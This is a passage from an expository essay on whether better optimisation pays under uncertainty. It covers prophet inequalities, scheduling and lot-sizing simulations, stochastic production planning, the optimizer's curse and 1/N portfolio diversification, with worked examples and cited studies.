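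This guarantee holds however long visitors stay, even if an adversary who knew her rule chose the length of her visit. But it gives little information about what usually happens. If most visitors stay for three days, most of them pay nothing extra. In the three-job example, the worst ratio is 3/2, but the average is 7/6. AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026) say in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* that assuming such an adversary can be "overly pessimistic".

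Schedulers can also minimize the largest shortfall from what they could have achieved with foresight, as *Robust Scheduling to Hedge Against Processing Time Uncertainty in Single-Stage Production* recommends when job times are very uncertain. The farmer's plan for all three kinds of year also beats his plan for average yields by this standard. Its largest shortfall is $11,130, in a bad year, compared with $19,667, in a good year, for the other plan.

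A prophet inequality is a guarantee for a planner who knows the odds. In the classic version, a gambler sees a series of offers one at a time and must accept or reject each one for good. The offers are independent and never negative, and the gambler knows their order and the odds for each in advance. A "prophet" who can see all the offers takes the highest. The gambler can always average at least half of what the prophet averages.

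*Prophet Inequalities* (2023) notes that a single fixed threshold is enough. Let M be the prophet's average, and suppose the gambler accepts the first offer of at least M/2. The proof has three steps:

1. Let p be the chance that at least one offer reaches M/2. The gambler then receives at least M/2 with probability p, which contributes pM/2 to the average.
2. The gambler also receives whatever the accepted offer is worth above M/2. With probability 1 − p no offer reaches M/2, so the gambler has at least that chance of still being in the game when any given offer arrives. Because the offers are independent, getting that far doesn't change the odds for the next one.
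3. The amounts by which all the offers exceed M/2 add up to at least M/2 on average, because the highest offer alone exceeds it by that much. The extra is therefore worth at least (1 − p)M/2, and the total is at least M/2.

No rule can guarantee the gambler more than half of the prophet's average. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (2019) describes the kind of case that sets this limit. Suppose the first offer is certain to be 1, and the second has a 1% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0. The gambler averages 1 either by accepting the first offer or by waiting for the second. The prophet takes 100 when it comes and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.99. Better planning can't raise the gambler's average, so the entire shortfall of 0.99 is EVPI.

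The gambler does much better when the offers are more ordinary. Suppose there are two offers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler's best rule is to accept the first if it is above 1/2, which earns 0.625 on average. The prophet earns 0.667 on average, so the gambler gets 94% as much.

The guarantee also depends on the assumptions. When all the offers have the same odds, AmaniHamedani and colleagues put the best possible guarantee at about 74.5% if the gambler knows those odds, and 1/e, or about 37%, if not. Knowing a little about the odds can be almost as useful as knowing them fully. For offers that arrive in random order, *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (2026) proves a guarantee of at least 69.02% for a gambler who knows only the prophet's average, slightly more than the 68.8% that researchers had previously proved for one who knows all the odds.

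### When uncertainty makes the calculation harder

An algorithm can do worse than the prophet because it lacks information or because it has limited computing power. To separate these two causes, researchers added a second benchmark, which *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (2024) calls a "philosopher". A philosopher has unlimited computing power but cannot see the future. In the notation above, the prophet earns W, the philosopher earns R, and a fast algorithm earns P.

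Suppose a taxi company has to assign each caller to a free car, or turn the caller away, without knowing who will call next. Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues (2021) studied this type of problem in *Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching*. No method can guarantee more than half of the prophet's result, but they found a fast method that guarantees 51% of the philosopher's. They also proved that getting within some fixed percentage of the philosopher's result is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem in NP.

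In their version, the company knows the order of the calls. Teng and Yang (2026), in *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching*, showed that estimating the philosopher's result to within some fixed percentage is still NP-hard when every call comes from the same known distribution and each caller has only two suitable cars.

If the company knew all the calls in advance, a computer could quickly find the best assignment. Uncertainty makes the calculation hard, which leaves more room for a better planner to gain. This is a second reason to doubt premise 2 as a general rule. However, these proofs are about the hardest cases, and the fixed percentage may be very small, so they don't show that a real taxi company loses much by using a simple method.

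Choosing a single offer is easier. AmaniHamedani and colleagues considered a gambler who knows that one of several sets of odds applies, but not which one. They found an algorithm that comes as close to the philosopher as the user wants, although more precision takes more time. When many sets of odds are possible, no algorithm can guarantee much more than 37% of the prophet's result, even if all the offers have the same odds. Planning still matters for anyone who isn't already close to the philosopher. In one of their examples with three offers, the philosopher averages about 5, while a gambler who doesn't use earlier offers to learn about the odds averages about 4 at best.

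## Experiments in scheduling and stock control with wrong forecasts

Researchers test premise 2, that uncertainty shrinks the optimality gap, by simulating factories and warehouses. They give several planning methods the same forecasts, make the actual job times or sales differ from those forecasts, and compare the costs. In some of the best-known experiments, careful plans lost most of their advantage over rules that a clerk could apply by hand. These results appear to support the premise strongly, but some of the experiments compared a careful plan that nobody updated with a simple rule that responded to events, and others used an "optimal" method that was not optimal for the problem being tested.

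### Fixed schedules and dispatch rules

In a job shop, each job has to visit several machines in its own order, and each machine handles one job at a time. The scheduler decides which job each machine does next, usually to finish the last job as early as possible. This problem is NP-hard. An exact method searches for the best sequence on every machine before work starts. A dispatch rule is a heuristic that picks one of the waiting jobs, such as the shortest, whenever a machine becomes free.

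Lawrence and Sewell (1997), in *Heuristic, optimal, static, and dynamic schedules when processing times are uncertain*, compared fixed schedules with updated ones on 53 standard job-shop problems, varying the uncertainty about job times. The performance of fixed sequences that were optimal for the estimated times quickly deteriorated relative to that of repeatedly updated heuristic schedules. As uncertainty grew, simple dispatch rules did as well as or better than more sophisticated methods.

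For example, a garage has two damaged cars. Car A is expected to need two hours of bodywork and car B three, in separate bays, and then each needs three hours in the only paint booth. The best plan is to paint A from hour 2 to hour 5 and B from hour 5 to hour 8. But A's bodywork ends up taking six hours. If the garage sticks to its sequence, the booth is empty until hour 6 and both cars are ready by hour 12. If it paints whichever car is ready first, B goes in at hour 3 and A at hour 6, and both are ready by hour 9.

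The simple rule wins because it uses the fact that B was ready and A was not, which the garage didn't know when it made its plan. A planner who recalculated at hour 3 would also know this and paint B at once. So the poor results of fixed schedules are evidence for updating a plan, not for calculating less.

Lawrence and Sewell also applied exact methods dynamically, recalculating the schedule as work progressed, so outdated schedules may not explain their whole result. But recalculating an optimal schedule from estimated times still treats the estimates as exact. The best policy allows for the whole range of possible times. It can't do worse on average than a dispatch rule, but the experiment doesn't show how much better it could do.

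Schedulers often do better when they allow for uncertainty. *Forecasting policies for scheduling a stochastic due date job shop* (2000) describes a very simple way to leave room for delays, by multiplying the expected job times by some factor before giving them to an ordinary scheduling program. This improved the schedules by about 25% on a measure that combined average and worst-case shortfalls, without any change to the program.

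Another approach is to plan only some of the decisions. *Optimization of schedule robustness and stability under random machine breakdowns* (Goren and Sabuncuoglu, 2009) describes a method that Wu and colleagues published in 1999. It used an exact search to settle part of the sequence in advance and left the rest to a dispatch rule once work had started. Over a wide range of disturbances, this method did better than traditional ones that decided everything in advance or everything on the spot.

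Goren and Sabuncuoglu studied a single machine with random breakdowns and variable job times. They designed a heuristic that searches for a schedule with good average results and compared it with an exact method that had the same aim. The heuristic came close to the optimum on average, which supports premise 1 even under uncertainty. It also did significantly better than several earlier heuristics, so uncertainty had not made all the methods equally good.

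The value of a dispatch rule also depends on how easily a factory can change its plan. In a review of scheduling research, Aytug and colleagues (2003) report repeated findings that planning for the whole factory can do much better than dispatching when many jobs compete for a few key machines and uncertainty is relatively low. A manager in a chemical plant can't rely on reacting well, because changing the plan there may mean shutting down equipment for a long time, as the review also points out.

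More recent work uses machine learning to choose the next job. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) tested a learned scheduler against twelve dispatch rules in simulated shops where jobs arrived and machines failed at random. It finished the work between 0.4% and 2.2% sooner than the average rule. It also beat the best rule on six of the eight problem sizes, by at most about 1.1%, and lost to it on the other two by about 0.5% and 1.4%. No single rule was best at every size, so a manager would have had to know which one to use. These differences are small, but all thirteen methods are quick ones and could be well short of the best policy.

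### How much to order, and when

Lot-sizing is the problem of deciding how much to order or make at a time. Each batch has a fixed overhead, such as a delivery fee or the time it takes to set up a machine, so small batches are wasteful, but large batches need more storage.

Suppose a bakery uses 10 bags of flour a week. Each delivery costs 50, whatever its size, and storing a bag for a week costs 1. An order for one week costs 50. An order for two weeks costs 60, or 30 a week, because the baker stores 10 bags for a week. An order for three weeks costs 80, or 26.7 a week, and an order for four weeks costs 110, or 27.5 a week, so ordering for three weeks is cheapest per week.

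The baker can find this answer with any of several simple rules:

- **Economic order quantity:** order √(2KD/h) bags, where K is the delivery fee, D the weekly use and h the weekly cost of storing a bag. This gives √(2 × 50 × 10/1), or about 32 bags, and the nearest whole number of weeks is three.
- **Silver–Meal:** keep adding weeks to the order until the average cost per week starts to rise.
- **Incremental part-period:** keep adding weeks as long as the order's total storage cost is no more than the delivery fee. Storage costs 30 for three weeks and 60 for four, so the baker stops at three.

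If the bakery's needs vary from week to week, these rules can give different answers, and none of them is always best. In 1958 Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin published an exact method. It relies on a fact that Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000) explain in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*: in an optimal plan, each order covers the needs of a whole number of weeks. Let F(t) be the lowest possible cost of supplying the first t weeks, and C(j, t) the cost of one order that arrives in week j and lasts through week t. Then F(0) = 0 and

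F(t) = min [F(j − 1) + C(j, t)], over all j from 1 to t.

For the bakery, F(1) = 50, F(2) = 60, F(3) = 80 and F(4) = 110. The number of steps grows as the square of the number of weeks, so the problem isn't NP-hard in this form.

Even so, Kazan and colleagues note that a simple heuristic such as Silver–Meal can often beat this exact method on a rolling horizon. With a rolling horizon, the planner plans several periods ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with new data.

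If the baker can see only four weeks ahead, the cheapest plan for those weeks is a single order of 40 bags, which costs 110. A baker who uses Silver–Meal orders 30 bags and needs another delivery in week 4, for a four-week cost of 130. Over twelve weeks, however, three orders of 40 cost 330 and four orders of 30 cost 320. The exact method costs more over the twelve weeks, even though every forecast was correct, because it minimizes cost over only four weeks at a time.

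*Improved Rolling Schedules for the Dynamic Single-Level Lot-Sizing Problem* (Stadtler, 2000) fixed this defect by counting only part of an order's fixed cost if the order will also serve weeks beyond the planning window. A delivery in week 4 would serve weeks 4, 5 and 6, so the baker counts a third of its fee. Ordering 30 bags now and more in week 4 then costs 80 + 50/3, or about 97, which is less than 110, so the baker orders 30 bags. In Stadtler's tests, the exact method with this change did at least as well as well-known heuristics, and the length of the window made little difference.

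A planner can also extend the window with rough forecasts. Urban and Russell (1993) found that this was worthwhile even when the forecast errors were relatively large, and that it helped the Wagner–Whitin method more often than earlier research had suggested. Much of the apparent advantage of simple rules on a rolling horizon therefore came from a correctable mistake, which was to treat the end of the window as the end of the problem.

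### What forecast errors did to the rules

The lot-sizing result that best fits premise 2 comes from De Bodt and Van Wassenhove's 1983 simulation of stock control on a rolling horizon, with errors added to the forecasts. According to *Demand forecast accuracy and performance of inventory policies* (Dellaert and Jeunet, 2003), even small errors raised costs dramatically, and the various lot-sizing rules tended to perform equally badly.

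Wemmerlöv tested fourteen lot-sizing procedures in *The behaviour of lot-sizing procedures in the presence of forecast errors* (1989). Forecast errors caused both shortages and larger stocks. Adding safety stock, a reserve against unexpected demand, increased stocks further and led to more orders. The procedures behaved so differently with and without errors that Wemmerlöv questioned the relevance of research that ignored uncertainty, and thought researchers could offer managers few guidelines.

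Dellaert and Jeunet tested whether the 1983 finding also held for products with many components. In their smaller cases, a factory made one product from nine components over 60 periods, and each order took one or two periods to arrive. They varied the demand, the costs, the product's structure and the length of the planning window, which gave 480 cases for each level of forecast error.

A forecast error of 10% meant a standard deviation of 10% of average demand. In half of the cases, the standard deviation was the same for every future period. In the other half, it grew in proportion to how far ahead the period was, so with the longest window of 30 periods, a nominal 10% error reached 290% of average demand in the last period.

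They compared the three simple rules and the Wagner–Whitin method with two more rules. The periodic order quantity turns the economic order quantity into a fixed interval between orders, and the least unit cost rule minimizes the cost per item instead of the cost per week. The incremental part-period rule did best overall. The other methods cost more than it by these percentages:

| Method | No error | 10% error | 30% error | 50% error |
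|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wagner–Whitin | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Economic order quantity | 35.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Periodic order quantity | 11.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Least unit cost | 12.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Silver–Meal | 10.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The cost differences between the methods shrank as soon as the forecasts contained errors, but some persisted. At 50% error, three methods still cost about 5 or 6% more than the best one, so Dellaert and Jeunet rejected the claim that all methods become equal.

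The pattern was more extreme for products with 50 items, where the Wagner–Whitin method was too slow to include. The economic order quantity cost 83% more than the incremental part-period rule with perfect forecasts, 1.2% more at 10% error, and 2.9% less at 50% error. The periodic order quantity cost 86% more with perfect forecasts and about 7% more once forecasts had errors.

Better forecasts cut costs far more than a better rule did. In the smaller cases, eliminating a 10% forecast error cut costs by about half for most methods and by 40% for the economic order quantity. Reducing the error from 60% to 10% cut them by only 5 to 12%, so a company with poor forecasts would gain little from making them somewhat better.

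This looks like strong support for premise 2, but percentages can fall because the total has risen. If the incremental part-period rule costs 100 with perfect forecasts, the reported savings imply that it costs about 211 at 10% error and 229 at 50%. In the same units, the extra cost of each other method is roughly:

| Method | No error | 10% error | 50% error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wagner–Whitin | 7 | 3 | 5 |
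| Economic order quantity | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| Periodic order quantity | 12 | 7 | 13 |
| Least unit cost | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Silver–Meal | 10 | 10 | 11 |

These figures are approximate because they combine averages of percentages. But they suggest that switching from three of the five methods to the best rule would save about as much money at 50% forecast error as with perfect forecasts. Only the economic order quantity did as well as the best rule at 50% error.

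The total probably doubled because of the safety stocks. To make the methods comparable, Dellaert and Jeunet reran each simulation with increasing safety stocks until no shortage occurred in any period. Most companies accept an occasional shortage, because stock that covers the worst case is expensive to store. With smaller safety stocks, the difference between rules would probably have been a larger share of the total.

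The experiment also doesn't measure the optimality gap, because the Wagner–Whitin method's plans weren't optimal in the simulation. Even with no forecast errors, they cost 7% more than a rule of thumb's. The method is optimal for one item over a fixed period, but in the simulation the period kept moving and the items depended on one another. An order for bicycles creates a need for wheels, so the cheapest schedule for bicycles may force an expensive one for wheels. The planner also treated each forecast as the true demand, so it missed the improvement that VSS measures.

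### Planners who allow for the errors

Dural-Selcuk, Rossi and colleagues (2019) measured the gap in *The benefit of receding horizon control* by simulating stock control for one product over 24 periods, with 216 combinations of costs and demand patterns. The planner knew the odds for each period's demand but not the outcome. When the product was out of stock, customers waited, at a cost to the seller.

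The best policy for this problem uses two numbers in each period, s and S. If the stock is below s, the planner orders enough to raise it to S. Calculating the best values takes a long time, but the researchers could do it for problems of this size, so they knew the lowest average cost that any planner with the same information could achieve.

One simpler method fixed the dates and sizes of all 24 periods' orders at the start, and cost 12.9% more than the best policy on average. Another fixed only the dates and chose the sizes later, and cost 1.6% more. When the planner recalculated the plan each period and carried out only the next decision, these gaps fell to 0.5% and about 0.25%. The replanning used no new forecasts, only the amount of stock left.

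The gaps also depended on how variable demand was. The percentages below are the standard deviation of demand as a share of its average:

| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything fixed at the start | 5.2% | 12.4% | 21.2% |
| Dates fixed, sizes chosen later | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Everything fixed, but recalculated each period | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

All three gaps grew with uncertainty, the opposite of what premise 2 implies. One heuristic was an exception and got closer to the optimum as demand became more variable, from 6.0% to 3.9%. Yet the gap for the recalculated plan stayed below 1%, so a much better planner would have gained almost nothing. This supports the conclusion people usually draw from premise 2, but for a different reason, which is that a mediocre plan is good enough if the planner can easily correct it every period.

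Correcting a schedule can be expensive. Factory managers call frequent changes "nervousness", and Kazan and colleagues list the costs of adding production runs, cancelling them and changing their size. Dural-Selcuk and colleagues left these costs out of their comparison. They also gave every method the correct odds, whereas a real planner has to estimate them.

Better planning made much more difference in a simulation of whole factories. Schlenkrich, Seiringer and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization*, modelled factories that made products in several stages while customers revised their orders every week. Each revision was typically 7.5% of an average order, and twelve weeks of revisions add up to about 26%. The time needed to set up the machines also varied at random. The researchers compared three methods on a rolling horizon:

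- **Material requirements planning (MRP):** the standard industrial method. The planner works backwards from the delivery dates, allowing a fixed time for each step and ignoring limits on machine capacity.
- **Optimizing for the latest forecast:** a program finds a nearly optimal plan that respects the capacity limits, but treats the current orders as final.
- **Optimizing for many outcomes:** a program does the same for 30 possible versions of future demand at once.

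The researchers tuned each method by trying many settings, including 504,000 simulation runs for MRP alone. With the machines busy 85% of the time, the costs per week were:

| Method | Eight products | One product | Mixed factory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MRP, no safety stock | 14,210 | 71,093 | 22,522 |
| MRP, best safety stock | 10,958 | 71,093 | 22,522 |
| Latest forecast, no safety stock | 30,698 | 63,342 | 38,537 |
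| Latest forecast, best safety stock | 7,813 | 23,255 | 13,243 |
| Many outcomes, no safety stock | 8,767 | 24,084 | 18,819 |
| Many outcomes, best safety stock | 7,519 | 22,438 | 17,371 |

Without safety stock, the plan that was nearly optimal for the latest forecast cost more than twice as much as the standard method in the eight-product factory. With safety stock, it cost 29% less. The safety stock compensated for the uncertainty left out of the program, as the longer job times did for the scheduler. The best optimized plan for each factory cost between 31% and 68% less than the best version of MRP, so better planning still had an advantage under uncertainty.

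The 68% saving in the one-product factory depends heavily on the assumed cost of late deliveries. The cheaper plan met only about 77% of orders on time, while MRP met nearly all of them by holding very large stocks. A company that loses customers over late deliveries might prefer MRP, even though it was three times as expensive under the assumed costs.

Schlenkrich and colleagues also varied the size of the customers' revisions in a simpler factory where machines were busy 95% of the time. When each revision was typically 2.5% of an average order, planning for many outcomes cost 5% less than planning for the latest forecast. When revisions were typically 12.5%, it cost 23% less, so the advantage grew with the uncertainty, as it did for the shopkeeper.

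In the mixed factory, however, the more sophisticated program cost 31% more than optimizing for the latest forecast with a good reserve. It planned for many versions of demand but assumed fixed set-up times, and when the real ones varied, jobs piled up at the machines. Adding an allowance for set-up times and some overtime reduced its costs, but they remained higher. A large stock of finished goods protects against delays of any kind, including those left out of the plan.

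Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. Uncertainty shrinks the advantage of a planner who treats forecasts as facts, and can turn it into a disadvantage. It often increases the advantage of a planner who allows for forecast errors over one who doesn't. The gap between a good heuristic and the best policy can still be tiny, as it was for one product with known odds and free replanning. For the simulated factories, that gap is unknown because nobody knows the best policy.

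### Savings at UPS and Google

Simulations don't show whether better optimization helps in practice, where the inputs are at least as messy. UPS has said that its route-planning software, ORION, saves about 100 million miles of driving a year, worth $300 million to $400 million. That is roughly 7 miles per working day for each of its approximately 55,000 drivers.

The figure compares ORION, itself a heuristic, with the way drivers planned their routes before, so it doesn't show how close either is to the optimum. ORION's main inputs are fairly reliable, since UPS knows which parcels are on the van and the distances between addresses hardly change. So the saving is mostly evidence about premise 1. It shows that experienced drivers' routes could be improved by enough to save hundreds of millions of dollars.

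In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, test them and improve the best ones. One of its programs helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The scheduler has to place each job without knowing which jobs will arrive next, and a machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle wastes the idle capacity. According to Google, the program recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

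The program is a short formula that scores the available machines, so it is a heuristic much like a dispatch rule. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for acting without a forecast of the jobs, in a system that Google's engineers had already spent years improving. *DSevolve* (2026) applies a similar idea to factories. It uses language models to develop a portfolio of dispatch rules, on the grounds that no single rule is likely to stay effective through new orders, breakdowns and uncertain job times.

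A gain of 0.7% is about as small as premise 1 would suggest, but it is worth a great deal of money to a company of Google's size, and it recurs for as long as the formula stays in use. Anyone who learned the formula could use it, even if they couldn't have discovered it, so a planner who wanted to stay ahead of rivals this way would have to keep the formula secret or keep finding better ones.

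## Why optimising on poor estimates can lose to a simple rule

Under uncertainty, a careful plan can do worse than a crude one, as happened when stock planners treated forecasts as facts. One reason is that the option that looks best tends to be one whose value the planner has overestimated. The overestimate is likely to be larger when the planner compares more options.

### The optimizer's curse

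Suppose a company has to choose one of three projects, each with a true value of zero. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $1 million. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages about $850,000, so on average the company expects to gain that much from a project worth nothing.

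Smith and Winkler (2006) used this example in *The Optimizer's Curse* to show that the option that looks best is, on average, overrated. With 30 projects, the average disappointment would be about $2 million, according to a textbook passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the projects' true values are $1 million apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is $540,000. If they are $3 million apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to $70,000. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Because of a simulation error, they had originally published $220,000 instead of $540,000.

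When all the estimates are equally reliable and the planner knows nothing else about the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if it turns out worse than estimated. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

For example, a retailer wants to open one shop and picks the site with the highest estimated profit. The true yearly profits of possible sites follow a bell curve with an average of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. Ten sites are near the retailer's existing shops, and its estimates for them have a typical error of $5,000. Ten more are in unfamiliar towns, where the typical error is $20,000. If the retailer considers only the familiar sites, it earns $113,800 on average. If it considers all twenty, it picks an unfamiliar town 89% of the time and expects to earn $135,000 on average, but it actually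 earns $108,600, which is less than it would have earned by ignoring the unfamiliar towns.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner expected beforehand. If V is the estimate, m the average true value, τ the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors, the adjusted estimate is

m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average, with the unreliable ones pulled furthest. An estimate of 140 for an unfamiliar town shrinks to 108, while one of 115 for a familiar site shrinks only to 112. A retailer who chooses among all twenty sites this way earns about 114.1 on average, which is much better than 108.6 but only 0.3 better than the simple rule of ignoring unfamiliar towns.

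### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the highest average return for a given level of risk. The calculation requires each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets that is 350 numbers, which investors usually estimate from past returns. The simplest alternative, called 1/N, puts the same amount into each of the N assets and needs no estimates.

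DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of real returns. None of the models was consistently better. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation. In their 2006 draft, *1/N*, the models used the previous 120 months of data to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and chose again. Markowitz's method had these monthly Sharpe ratios:

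| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz from past data | 1/N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The draft explains the poor results with an example of two nearly identical assets. Both have an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best plan is to put half the money in each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's method allocates 635% of the money to the first asset and −535% to the second. An investor with $100 would have to borrow and sell $535 worth of the second asset and buy $635 worth of the first.

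This investor expects a return of about 14% but on average gets 8%, the same as from equal division. The standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%, so the optimisation has added risk without raising the average return. With real data, the recommended positions were often far more extreme.

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data Markowitz's method would need to beat 1/N. The formula is simplest if the investor knows everything except the average returns. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio, E that of equal division, and M the number of months of data. Then 1/N does better on average if

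S² − E² < N/M.

The left side is what the investor loses by not optimising, and the right side is what the investor loses by estimating N average returns from M months of data. With values typical of the US stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, an investor with 25 assets needs 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,086 months of data, which is 257 years. With 50 assets the figure doubles, and Collins notes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has popularised it as "about five hundred years".

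The number of months is so large partly because there is so little to gain over 1/N. If S were 0.40 and E were 0.20, the same formula would give 208 months, or about 17 years. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) proves that 1/N approaches the optimum as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out. To the extent that the stock market meets these conditions, 1/N wins because it is already nearly optimal.

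### Repairing the optimised portfolio

An investor can limit the damage by avoiding short selling, which means selling borrowed assets. In the two-asset example, the investor who overestimates the first asset's return then puts all the money into that asset. The portfolio's standard deviation is 20%, practically the same as for equal division, so the mistake is almost harmless. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that, for the portfolio with the lowest risk, a ban on short selling has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances.

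In the 2006 draft, a ban worked best when combined with minimising risk and ignoring the estimated average returns. This combination had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of the six datasets reported, although only one of the differences was statistically significant. Shrinking the estimated average returns without a ban did worse than 1/N on five of the six, because the method still relied too much on the estimates.

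Later researchers found more reliable improvements. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) credits Kirby and Ostdiek with two strategies that beat equal division even after trading costs, using only estimates of each asset's volatility or of its reward relative to risk. Yuan and Zhou beat equal division by mixing it with an optimised portfolio, but only when the number of assets was small compared with the number of months of data. *Horses for Courses* (Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye, 2020) recommends optimising the division among broad asset classes, then dividing the money equally among the shares within each class. According to *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* (Yan and Zhang, 2017), optimisers can outperform equal division even with many assets if some are mispriced, by exploiting the mispricing.

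The best mixture can also depend on how far ahead the planner is looking. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combined forecasts of US share returns based on 13 economic and financial indicators. They gave each forecast the weight

λ/N + (1 − λ)w,

where w is its optimised weight and λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen to minimise the error on a separate stretch of data. For forecasts one month ahead, the best λ was usually close to 1, which means nearly equal weights. Yet the mixture could predict better than the historical average return even when equal weights and optimised weights both predicted worse than it. For forecasts a year or two ahead, λ fell, and a method based on optimised weights did best. The gains were smaller when Feng and colleagues extended the data to 2024.

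### Bias, variance and the case for ignoring information

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the success of simple rules with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

The same prediction method can give different predictions when it is applied to different samples of data. Bias is the difference between the average of these predictions and the truth. Variance measures how much they change from one sample to the next. Noise is the random variation that remains even if the method has learned the true pattern.

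Suppose a café owner wants to know how many customers to expect on each day of the week. The true averages for the seven days typically differ from the overall average by 4 customers, and the number on any particular day varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 20. The owner could calculate a separate average for each day, which has no bias but a lot of variance. Using one average for the whole week adds bias, since Tuesdays and Saturdays do differ, but reduces the variance. The owner could also shrink each day's average towards the overall one. The average squared errors, before adding noise, are:

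| Weeks of records | Separate averages | One average | Shrunk averages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 27.8 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 16.6 | 3.4 |

After four weeks, the owner predicts much better by ignoring what day it is, but after a hundred weeks, doing so makes the predictions much worse. Shrinkage is the best method throughout, and its advantage over the better of the two simple methods is greatest between these two points. But when the owner predicts a particular day, noise adds 400 to every error figure, so even after 20 weeks shrinkage reduces the total error only from about 419 to 411, or 2%.

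The same trade-off appears in Gigerenzer and Brighton's study of London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, gave the best predictions of new observations.

They also review 20 comparisons of simple rules with multiple regression, a standard method that estimates the best weight for each clue. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. A rule called tallying gives every clue the same weight. Another, take-the-best, goes through the clues from most to least reliable and bases its prediction on the first one that distinguishes the two schools. Averaged over the 20 comparisons, regression fitted the known cases best, but both simple rules were more accurate on new cases. Take-the-best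 used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information can improve accuracy, even when gathering and processing it takes no effort. This goes further than the usual defence of heuristics, which is that they save effort in exchange for some accuracy. Barak and Edelman similarly warn that complex rules are more sensitive to noise. Gigerenzer and Brighton expect simple rules to do best when observations are few or noisy, but they don't claim that simple rules always win. In one artificial environment, take-the-best lost to a version that took account of how the clues were related.

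### A planner who can choose the simple rule

A better planner can estimate how large its errors are, shrink its estimates accordingly, and use the simple rule whenever that rule is best. Any investor can divide money equally among the N available assets (the 1/N rule), so the best policy based on past returns can't do worse on average than 1/N. DeMiguel and colleagues compared 1/N with 14 methods, but nobody has shown that any of them is the best policy. Gigerenzer and Brighton's comparisons have the same limitation.

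These studies are evidence against trusting estimates too much, and knowing how much to trust an estimate is part of planning well. In the retailer's case, a planner who shrinks the estimates does better than both the naive optimiser and the simple rule.

However, a planner who is never worse than a simple rule may still be hardly any better. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated a market in which they knew the true odds. With 25 assets, equal division had a Sharpe ratio of 0.1447 and the optimal portfolio had one of 0.1477, so even an investor who knew the odds exactly would have improved the ratio by only 2%. With 10 assets, the possible improvement was 9%.

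When the individual assets were much riskier, the ratio for equal division among 10 assets (1/N) fell to 0.0842, while the optimum stayed the same. This left plenty of room for a better plan, and minimising risk without short selling beat 1/N in almost every case. How much a good planner gains over a simple rule therefore depends on how well the rule suits the problem, which varies even between two simulated markets.

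Judging one's own errors also takes data. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a game in which the player wants whichever of ten boxes holds the most gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine are each wrong by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60.

Suppose the player knows that such boxes contain 45 coins on average. If the standard deviation of their contents is 5, the shrinkage formula lowers the estimate of 60 to about 49, and the player should take the 50. If the standard deviation is 10, the formula lowers the estimate to 54, and the player should take the box labelled 60. In the commenter's game all nine boxes held 45 coins, so a player who wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 10 would get 5 coins fewer than by taking the 50, even though the formula was right.

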